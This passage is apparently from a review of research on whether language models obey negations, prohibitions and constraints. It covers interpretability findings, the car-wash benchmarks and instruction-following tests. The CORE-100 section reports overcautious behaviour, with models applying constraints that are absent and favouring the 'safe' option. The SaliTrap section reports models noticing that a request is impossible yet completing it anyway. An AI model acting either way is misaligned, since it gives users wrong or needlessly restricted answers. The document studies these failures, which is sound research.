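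The "not" influences the last token of the prompt mostly indirectly, by first changing the states of the words that describe the kind of answer wanted, here "the capital of". Swapping what "the capital of" received from "not" had its largest effect, 15.1%, in layers 8 to 11. Swapping what the last token received from "the capital of" had its largest effect, 21.9%, in layers 22 to 25. Swapping what the last token received directly from "not" had an effect of at most 1.3%.

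By layer 22, the negation changes the last token's state in much the same way whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average of this change from the state, which restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3-12B. The method worked much less well in two other models. At layer 24, it raised the share of original answers from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B and left it at about 20% in Llama 3.1-8B. The evidence for a single shared signal therefore comes mostly from the Gemma models.

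Once the signal reaches the last token, some attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) in the later layers attend less to the word "Spain", from which they normally retrieve the answer. Other heads in these layers strengthen the general category, so that the answer will still be a city. Certain neurons in these layers' feed-forward networks, which process one token at a time, promote particular candidates such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was, so they don't determine which answer to exclude.

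The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. In questions without a negation, one head in layer 31 gives about 36% of its attention to "Spain" and its counterparts in other questions. With a negation, this falls to 8.6% when the model succeeds and to 17.2% when it repeats its old answer. If the model had missed the "not" in those failures, the attention would not have dropped.

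Yoon and colleagues then strengthened these changes in 606 pairs where Gemma 3-12B had repeated its answer. Blocking the information that five of the heads took from words like "Spain" changed only 5% of the answers. Doubling the negation's effect on 256 neurons changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. The same treatment worked on 33 to 46% of failures in three other models. Weak correction is therefore a cause of these errors, but more than half of the failures remained after treatment.

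Their explanation for the effect of confidence is less certain. They expected the heads that fetch the old answer to support it more strongly on questions where the model later failed. This did not happen in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-4B the support was weaker. Confidence is associated with failure, but something other than stronger support from these heads must make a confident answer harder to change.

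### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method. A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next word and turns these scores into probabilities. The method takes the change that the negation already makes to the scores and exaggerates it:

target scores = ordinary scores + β · (negated scores − ordinary scores).

The multiplier β starts at 1, which leaves the negated scores unchanged. It rises until another answer outscores the original answer by as much as the original outscored the runner-up on the ordinary question.

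Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, and that the negation changes these scores to 8 and 7. Both changes are in the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. In the training target, "Paris" has to lead by 4 points, the size of the original lead. Multiplying both changes by β = 8/3 gives this lead, with targets of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". With the same changes, a larger original lead would have required a larger β.

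Training with the new method on one set of factual questions raised the share of changed answers in Gemma 3-12B from 58% to 97% on new questions from the same set, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. The model's average on four tests of general ability barely moved, from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary training on example answers changed about as many answers, but the model then kept giving the same few replies. When the original answer was the model's top answer, ordinary training lowered the share changed from 34.2% to 18.8%, while the new method raised it only to 40.2%.

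The method enlarges a change that the negation already makes, so its success suggests that the change is usually in the right direction. This isn't proof, since other training methods also reduced the repetition.

### Would people answer "Madrid" too?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any answer would be correct. A reader might reasonably suspect a typo, especially since "What is now the capital of Spain?" differs by one letter. On the noisy-channel account, "Madrid" would then be a sensible answer to the question the writer probably meant. In 2022, Jang and colleagues similarly conjectured that large models treat a rare negation as a grammatical error and continue as if it weren't there.

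Yoon and colleagues didn't test people on their questions. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240, but only for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the whole question. GPT-5.6 Luna, which filtered the full set, was told to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness". The rates of 37 to 71% therefore can't be used to compare models with people, because nobody knows how often people would say "Madrid". The 13-year-olds in the earlier study did well, but their prompts explicitly asked for an incorrect or unnatural answer, so nobody would mistake the request for a typing error.

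The questions with "by no means" partly test whether models dismiss the negation as the user's mistake, since nobody types that phrase by accident. If models repeated their answers as often with "by no means" as with "not", that explanation would be unlikely. The published averages combine all four wordings, so they don't show this comparison. Another easy way to make the negation look deliberate would be to add a short introduction, such as "For a quiz, I need a wrong answer".

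The mechanism remains interesting despite the objection, because a model that discounts an odd "not" has still registered it. But the objection affects what we can infer about instructions from these failures. People who write "do not include the salary figures" have a reason for the "not", and a model that discounts an odd "not" in a question might still obey them. The other two studies use negations that are harder to mistake for slips.

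### The right preference in the middle, the wrong answer at the end

Zhou and colleagues tested six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible endings, in this case "dog" and "frog". Each sentence had a positive version that replaced "not" with "indeed". The test contained 648 such pairs, made from 162 questions in four wordings.

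They measured two things. Let D be the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog". The model is accurate on the negated version if

D(with "not") > 0,

and it is sensitive to the negation if

D(with "not") > D(with "indeed").

A model whose D rises from −5 to −1 is sensitive but still wrong, since it continues to prefer "frog".

| Model | Accurate with "indeed" | Accurate with "not" | Sensitive to "not" | Accurate with "not", later attention disabled |
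|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure, because it counts even the smallest shift in the right direction. But a model that skipped the "not" wouldn't shift in the right direction as often as 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that randomly chosen pairs of endings produced a smaller average shift.

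Zhou and colleagues argue that models with an accuracy near 50% on a choice between two answers are leaning towards the positive answer rather than guessing. They tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. The drop suggests that the model first learns which words go together, such as "amphibian" and "frog", and that this association remains when it later gets better at negation.

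In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier could tell from the model's state at the word "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined meaning "not an amphibian" to the last token. Disabling attention at the last token around that layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 increased accuracy. The middle layers thus compute a useful negated meaning, but attention slightly later counteracts it by promoting words associated with "amphibian".

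The last column of the table comes from disabling attention from a chosen layer onward, so that the last token could use only itself and the first token of the prompt. This left accuracy on positive prompts almost unchanged. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, ranging from layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1 to layer 28 of 36 in Qwen3. The researchers picked each model's best layer using the same prompts on which they report the gain, so the improvement on new prompts would probably be somewhat smaller. Even with this advantage, about a third of the answers were still wrong, so competition from later attention explains only some of the failures.

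### Building "solid" or removing "gas"

A model could handle "not a gas" by suppression, making words related to gas less likely and so leaving other words relatively more likely. Or it could use construction, representing the meaning of the whole phrase and promoting words such as "solid". Zhou and colleagues looked for both by identifying the words that the output of attention in layers 10 to 18 most promotes and most suppresses. Another language model then judged which of these words were relevant.

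For more than 80% of the prompts, at least one layer promoted a word that fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". For just over 30%, the model suppressed words related to the original concept. Both effects were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention had the largest effect. The researchers conclude that models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original concept, but rely more on construction.

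Yoon and colleagues put more weight on suppression than Zhou and colleagues do, partly because the two studies use different materials. "Not a gas" has natural opposites that a model can represent directly. "Not the capital of Spain" has no opposite, only thousands of other places, so a model has little to construct beyond the category "city" and some candidate within it. The studies also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a separate shortcut that overrides a sound negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong candidate. Both could happen in one model, but no study has yet tested both explanations on the same set of failures.

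### Forbidden words

In Rana's study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete a sentence with exactly one word while avoiding a forbidden word. For example, it had to complete "The capital of France is ___" without using "Paris". The 2,500 prompts included idioms, facts, common sense and invented scenes. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in total.

Before adding the prohibition, Rana measured P₀, the probability that the model's answer would begin with the forbidden word. This is a direct measure of how strong the prior answer is. The probability p that an answer breaks the rule then follows

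p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For a word the model would otherwise use 10% of the time, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and p is about 6%. For a word it would use 90% of the time, the sum is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and p is about 39%. Each rise of 0.1 in P₀ multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1.3.

| P₀ without the prohibition | Formula at the middle of the range | Violations observed |
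|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 6% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 11% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 17% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 27% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 39% | 43.9% |

The formula gets the overall trend right, but the observed violation rate hardly rises between the third and fourth ranges. Although the strength of the prior answer matters a great deal, the formula predicts individual prompts poorly, since some with a very strong prior answer never led to a violation and others always did.

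The prohibition clearly reduces use of the forbidden word. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, where the model would nearly always have used the word without the rule, it avoided the word in 56% of samples. But the task makes compliance harder than it needs to be, because "The capital of France is ___" has no good one-word answer once "Paris" is forbidden. The model has to break the rule or give a worse answer, so some violations may occur when it has processed the prohibition correctly but favoured the correct answer. An instruction such as "summarise the report without naming the client" doesn't force that choice.

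### Where success and failure part

Rana translated the last token's state at each of the 28 layers into a prediction, to see when the forbidden word appeared. The word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 (counting from 0), with or without the prohibition in the prompt and whether or not the model obeyed. The probabilities diverged in layers 22 to 27. For the prompts with the strongest prior answers, the final probability without the prohibition was 0.94 in cases where the model would disobey it and 0.93 in cases where the model would obey. Adding the prohibition lowered the probability to 0.86 in the first group and 0.22 in the second.

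In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that later attention promotes the wrong answer. However, the models and tasks differ, and a prohibition that quotes the forbidden word gives attention a specific word to suppress. Which part of the network causes the failure may depend on the kind of negation.

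Rana also used activation patching on 250 of the prompts, replacing the last token's state with its state from the same prompt without the prohibition. Replacing it at any layer from 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, replacing it at the last layer raised the probability by 0.38, because this removed the suppression. In failures, replacing it at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, because the prohibition had made the forbidden word more likely at that layer.

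The model may have processed the prohibition by layer 17 even though the early layers show no effect, since the states of other tokens can hold it and later layers can still retrieve it from there. The test would also miss an early lean towards "Paris" that was the same with and without the prohibition. The layer-by-layer predictions make such a lean unlikely, though a state might contain one in a form that doesn't translate into words.

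### Does naming the forbidden word backfire?

The instruction "Do not say Paris" mentions the word the model is supposed to avoid, and a mention alone can lead a model to answer with that word. Kassner and Schütze showed this by putting a single word before a statement that contained no negation. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk".

Rana tested whether this happens with prohibitions by comparing the forbidden word's probability with and without one. The prohibition raised that probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. This was most typical when the model would rarely have used the word anyway. In failures where the word's probability without the prohibition (P₀) was below 0.2, the prohibition raised it by an average of 0.41, so the model probably wouldn't have used the word if it hadn't been mentioned. Such failures were rare, occurring in 62 of about 1,000 prompts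 in that range.

Attention does not predict these failures. The last token attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. The first version of Rana's paper lacked this comparison and contained several measurement errors. The revised version reruns all the experiments. Many explanations of model failures rest on a pattern found in the failures, and this case shows why researchers need to look for it in the successes too.

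Rana suggests leaving the word out of the instruction, for example by writing "do not mention any cities". That is sensible advice for the quarter of failures in which naming the word did harm, but Rana didn't test it. It may also make the instruction less precise, since a user who wants to avoid one client's name can't always replace it with a category.

In another 39.9% of failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the model still produced the word. In the remaining 32.9%, the probability changed little, and these look most like cases in which the model ignored the rule. But when a probability is close to 1, a small change can reflect a considerable effect. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 counts as little change, although it reduces the odds from 99:1 to 19:1. Measuring the change in odds would show in how many of these failures the prohibition had no effect.

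### Registered, then outweighed

The same kinds of model handle "not" very well when no strong answer competes with it. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models translate sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" between English and three other languages. The models kept the negation almost every time. Yoon and colleagues also tested four of these models (two Gemma 3 models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B) and found that they repeated the original answer in 47 to 71% of cases.

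Nguyen and colleagues could also control the negation directly. They averaged the difference between the states for negated and ordinary sentences, then added it to or subtracted it from the states of the sentence being translated. In Gemma 3-12B, adding it to English sentences produced a negated translation in 99% of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 95%. Random changes of the same kind almost never worked. Translation is an easier task, because the model only has to carry the "not" across without working out what it implies. But the result does show that these models represent the word in a usable form.

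The order of events counts against early commitment in the layers, which predicts that the last token leans towards "Madrid" before the negation reaches it. In Gemma 3-12B, the negation reaches the last token mainly in layers 22 to 25, before the influence of "Spain" on that token peaks in layers 28 to 31. In Llama-3.1-8B, "not" has joined its object by layer 4, and the shortcut comes in around layer 17. In Qwen2.5-7B, success and failure look alike until layer 22 of 28. These results fit a model that registers the negation but either outweighs it with a strong prior answer or applies it too weakly to control the result. They come from short questions with short answers and from open models of at most 12 billion parameters, so they can't show where GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 goes wrong.

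None of the three studies tests a qualifier that comes late in the text. The route that Yoon and colleagues traced depends on the "not" coming first, because it works mainly by changing the states of "the capital of". In "Name the capital of Spain, or rather, any city except that one", causal attention prevents the qualifier from changing the states of those earlier words, so it has to affect the answer directly or through the words that follow it. In Gemma 3-12B, the direct path carried almost none of the effect, though a model may use it more when the usual path is unavailable. Repeating the path experiment with trailing qualifiers would show whether it does.

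## Do qualifiers and constraints control the answer or only shift it?

A negation that makes "Madrid" less likely but leaves it as the top answer shifts the answer without controlling it. Researchers have studied the same distinction with a question that spread on social media in February 2026. The user says they want to wash their car and adds, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

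Most other models also said "walk". In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich found that 42 of the 53 gave that answer on a single try, and only five said "drive" every time in ten more tries. Of 10,000 people who faced the same choice, 71.5% said "drive". The models usually explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, which would be good advice for almost any other errand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still chose "walk".

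The car-wash question doesn't state that the car has to come along, so a model can fail because it never infers this. By contrast, a qualifier such as "unless it mentions the merger" is written in the instruction. The car-wash question therefore can't test whether models skip written qualifiers, but researchers can use it to study how a model combines a constraint with a strong familiar answer, because they can change the distance while keeping the constraint the same.

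### Two curves

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They made seven open models answer immediately and calculated

s = log P("walk") − log P("drive").

A positive score means the model favors walking. The comparison case varies the distance to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If the constraint controlled the decision, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Its curve would also be flat, because the distance would no longer matter. If the constraint only added weight, the curve would keep the shape of the coffee-shop curve but sit lower:

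s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a fixed negative amount.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Prefers driving to the car wash from | Prefers driving to the coffee shop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
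| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

All seven car-wash curves changed with distance, and each resembled the same model's coffee-shop curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Qwen3-32B, for example, recommends walking to a car wash until it is about 2 kilometres away, then recommends driving because of the distance, as it would for a coffee shop.

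The two GPT-OSS models show why a correct answer can mislead. At 10 metres, the smaller one favours walking to the car wash by about 15 to 1, and the larger one favours driving by about 8 to 1. Yet the constraint shifts their scores by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.5. The larger model gets the question right mainly because it only weakly prefers walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

The shift varies more with distance in some models than in others. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages only 4.9. Two curves can be highly correlated even when one is much steeper, so the constraint may weaken the effect of distance in some models as well as adding a fixed amount. It still doesn't remove that effect, as it would if it controlled the answer.

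Li and colleagues found similar curves for a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six models other than GPT-OSS-120B answered only nine of 108 prompts correctly. But a constraint that only shifts a model's preference can still shift it far enough to produce the right answer. When the researchers varied the price from $0 to $500 at a cheap shop that didn't offer the service needed, the curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but five of the six models tested chose correctly at every price.

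These scores describe what a model prefers before it has reasoned, not the computation behind the preference. Researchers could run a similar experiment with the merger email by varying how urgently the user wants the team to have the summary, from "when you get a chance" to "they need it in five minutes". If "unless it mentions the merger" controls the decision, the model should hold the email back however urgent the request is. If the clause only makes sending less likely, the model should become more likely to send the email as the urgency increases. None of the studies here has tried this with a written "unless".

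### What happens when the constraint goes away

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote a broader test of 500 prompts called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark). When a constraint applied, 14 models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They got 61.5% of these prompts right, compared with 82 to 93% for other kinds of constraint. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading cue weakened.

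A model can score well on such questions without considering the constraint, by always choosing the cautious option. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there, but a model that always says "drive" will give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions differing by one fact. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch.

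Five people from a pool of 22 trained raters judged each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and the one-fact change reversed it. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version. The main measure is selectivity:

S = P(constrained action, constraint applies) − P(constrained action, constraint absent).

GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action, such as driving to the car wash, in 92% of cases where the constraint applied and 31% of cases where it was absent. Its selectivity, the difference between these rates, was 0.61, compared with 0.87 for the human raters. A model that always drove or always walked would score 0 because its two rates would be equal.

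| Model | Constrained action when the constraint applies | Constrained action when it is absent | Selectivity | Gain from stating the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
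| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | +0.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | +0.16 |

The human figure somewhat overstates human performance, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test. The models still differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranked only fourth in selectivity because it often applied constraints that weren't there.

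The last column of the table comes from adding a clause that states the constraint, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Li and colleagues compared it with an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, so the gains came from the content of the added clause. The gains were largest for the models that missed constraints most often. With the constraint stated, all ten models chose the constrained action in at least 95% of cases.

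This suggests that many of the errors come from failing to infer the constraint, not from giving too little weight to a written one. But the clause about the couch also makes carrying the couch sound absurd, while "unless it mentions the merger" doesn't make sending the email sound absurd. A written "unless" may therefore help models less than these clauses did.

### More caution than the facts require

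In CORE-100, all ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed present ones. For GPT-5.4, the error rates were 31% and 8%, respectively. If models simply gave constraints too little weight, misses would be the more common error.

GPT-5.4's most common choice in each scenario shows the same pattern. The model switched correctly between the two versions in 63 of 100 scenarios, chose the constrained action in both versions in 29, and chose the other action in both in eight. The deciding fact therefore didn't change its usual answer in 37 scenarios, and in most of those the model was too cautious. A general preference for the safe option could produce this result even in a model that gives real constraints plenty of weight.

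The car-wash type of constraint is an exception. In scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, the models together missed the constraint in 27% of cases and applied it wrongly in 19%. When such a constraint applied, GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action only 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Underweighting the constraint is therefore still a reasonable explanation for the original failure, but not for most errors in CORE-100.

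Excessive caution can also make a remedy look better than it is. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its HOB score, which counts only prompts it got right ten times out of ten, from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.04. Only one of 12 planned comparisons of prompts and models showed a small but reliable improvement, of 0.04.

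Grading can also create the appearance of caution. When Li and colleagues told a grader model what the constraint was, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in scenarios without the constraint. A grader without that information made no mistakes.

### Noticing the problem and going along with it

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the pull of prominent but irrelevant details "salience bias". They tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that can't succeed but contain numbers that make them look like arithmetic problems. In one, a shopper asks how much change to expect when paying a supermarket bill with amusement-park tokens. In another, a worker asks how many trips it will take to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel.

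The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to calculate in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues revised and selected the requests to make strong models fail. Within each of the four types of problem, models did worse on requests with more numbers, but these were different requests, so they may have been harder for other reasons.

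Many failures happened even though the model had recognised the problem. GLM-5.1 recognised it early and declined in 27.1% of cases, but in another 44.0% it recognised it early and still produced the plan or calculation. It therefore went along with the request in about 62% of the cases where it noticed early. Wu and colleagues report a compliance rate of 86.2% for this model once it has noticed a problem, but that figure excludes the cases where it noticed and declined.

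The researchers then took requests that four models had gone along with in this way, removed the story, and asked only whether the underlying action was possible. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They therefore had the relevant knowledge, and in these cases had even mentioned the problem, but didn't act on it. This resembles the explanation that models understand a qualifier but don't obey it.

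On SaliTrap, telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was possible raised its success rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. But SaliTrap has no matching requests that can succeed, so a prompt that made the model too ready to call tasks impossible could produce the same improvement. Paired scoring exposed this problem in HOB.

### Instructions that go against habit

Many of the instructions in *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) are stated explicitly, unlike the car-wash constraint. The researchers identified conventions in the answers that developers typically use to train assistants, then wrote instructions that go against those conventions. For example, one prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique but forbids lists and multiple paragraphs. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

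| Model | All English questions | Unusual formatting | Instructions changed partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 47.5 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6 | 29.3 | 39.5 |

These 2025 models often broke explicit rules about formatting, likely because assistants usually give advice in lists or short paragraphs. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.2 on the English questions, against 40.3 for a version that doesn't. When the researchers took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. The models can therefore sometimes produce the right kind of answer, though this measure is generous, because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each try would reach about 90% with 32 tries.

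The questions whose instructions change partway through come closest to testing early commitment in the text. In one, the user asks about gemstones, withdraws that question, asks and withdraws others, and finally asks only how many sides a triangle has. A model that committed to the first request would talk about gemstones.

Some apparent failures have another explanation. One prompt contained a request to summarise a passage, followed by "For now, do not summarize the text" and a request to repeat the passage below with three emojis. Claude 4 Opus summarised the first passage and added emojis to the second. The graders counted this as ignoring the new instruction, but the model may have understood it as applying only to the second passage.

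*Inverse IFEval* also lacks paired versions of its requests, with and without the prohibition, so we can't tell whether the prohibition had any effect. A model that uses paragraphs when told not to might still use them less often than it would have otherwise. Some questions are also difficult for reasons unrelated to habit, such as those that require an exact number of spelling mistakes in each sentence.

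### Is a familiar pattern the same as a gist?

A gist concerns one text, whereas a familiar pattern is a link a model has learned between a cue and a response, such as "short distance" and "walk". A reader who kept only the gist of the car-wash question would still know that it was about washing a car. A model could keep that information too and still answer wrongly by giving the distance more influence.

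The models' scores changed gradually with the distance, a detail that a gist should lose. Hiding or replacing the distance shifted every model in the sweeps toward driving, while doing the same to the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The effect sizes are only rough evidence because they depended heavily on the replacement text.

Word order also makes early commitment in the text a poor explanation. The user mentions washing the car before "50 meters", so the model's states for the distance can include the goal, and a model that held on to its first reading too strongly should favour driving. Making the model restate the goal can still help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 85%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), however, a newer model scored only 0 to 30% when the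 same format was part of a long prompt.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to how often each pattern appeared in the training data. It tested models on 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. In its example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model might choose Einstein because training text so often links him with relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and models often answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

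Their mathematical argument says that the odds of the familiar answer depend on the ratio

frequency of the familiar pattern / frequency of the correct pattern.

Hu and colleagues derive this by assuming that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. They intend the assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in training, but they also apply the argument to the car wash, where the sweeps show that the goal does change the odds. Frequency could explain why the preference for walking is so strong, but the assumption rules out the shift Li and colleagues measured.

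The excessive caution in CORE-100 fits better with the idea that the model keeps only the gist of the prompt. A model that registers only that someone is moving furniture may recommend the same action for a lamp as for a couch, even though the right action depends on the object. But a tendency to recommend the safer option would produce the same answer, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

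In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal state at the last token whether a constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that the models had kept more than the topic. But the scenarios came from HOB, where the two versions often differ in more than the constraint, so the classifier may have relied partly on other wording differences.

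Li, Krishnan and Padman then used activation patching to replace that state with one from a prompt that stated the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the answer towards the correct one by 6.4 nats. It had little effect when the constraint was absent, so the new state wasn't simply carrying the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, the replacement changed almost nothing, although writing the constraint into the prompt did improve that model's answers. The stated constraint must therefore affect that model's answers through something other than the replaced state.

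Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the familiar cue and the deciding detail independently. "The car wash is on Elm Street. Should I walk or drive?" keeps the topic but removes the short distance. If a familiar pattern causes the error, most models should now answer "drive", whereas a model that picked up only the gist of the question could still get it wrong. The instruction "Put the blue folder on the left shelf, unless it is empty" has a deciding detail but no strong familiar answer. If models shelved a full folder correctly but also shelved an empty one, a familiar pattern would be an unlikely cause, and shallow reading would be a better explanation.

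## Does it help to move the qualifier or repeat the prompt?

If a model sends the merger email because it read "Email the summary to the whole team" before the "unless" clause, giving it the clause earlier should help. A user can put the clause first or paste the whole prompt twice. Neither method requires access to the model's internal states, so researchers can try both on commercial models.

Suppose a prompt has n tokens and the model receives it twice. Token i of the second copy is at position n + i, and its state at layer l is

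h(n+i, l) = F( h(1, l−1), …, h(n, l−1), …, h(n+i, l−1) ).

When the prompt is repeated, states 1 to n cover the entire first copy, so the states for the second "Email the summary" can reflect the "unless" clause. Causal attention leaves the first copy's states unchanged, so later tokens can draw on either an unconditional or a conditional reading of the instruction.

### The whole prompt twice

Leviathan and colleagues ran their 70 tests in February and March 2025 on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which answered without step-by-step reasoning. They used five standard sets of science, general-knowledge and maths questions and two tasks of their own. Three of the standard sets are multiple-choice, and the models answered these both with the question first and with the options first. The 47 gains were significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), but chance alone would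 produce only about three or four such gains and as many losses.

Repeating the prompt improved multiple-choice results more when the options came before the question. In that order, a model first reads the options without the question, and the second copy lets it reread them with the question already in context. As a control, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated one. This didn't help, so the gains didn't come from a longer input alone.

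Repeating the prompt produced strong gains in every model on the two custom tasks. In one, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.3% to 97.3%. On the first pass through the list, nothing indicates that the names will need to be counted. This is a retrieval failure, since the list has no initial interpretation that later words could overturn.

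None of the seven benchmarks was designed to test negation or qualifiers. Some questions contain them, such as one about which combination is "a mixture rather than a compound", but the researchers didn't score these separately. Easier retrieval could therefore explain much of the overall gain. A direct test would give models the merger instruction either once or twice, with and without the "unless" clause, and check whether repeating the instruction helps more when the clause is included.

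When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in five of 28 tests, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which already gives them a second copy of part of it.

### Did the model forget, or read too early?

Ok and Lee tested whether models scored worse with the passage after the question and options because they forgot the options. When asked to repeat each option exactly, the models succeeded in 94.7% of cases with the passage last and 93.5% with it first, so they hadn't forgotten the options. Repeating the options in the prompt after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points lost, slightly more than patching the options' states did.

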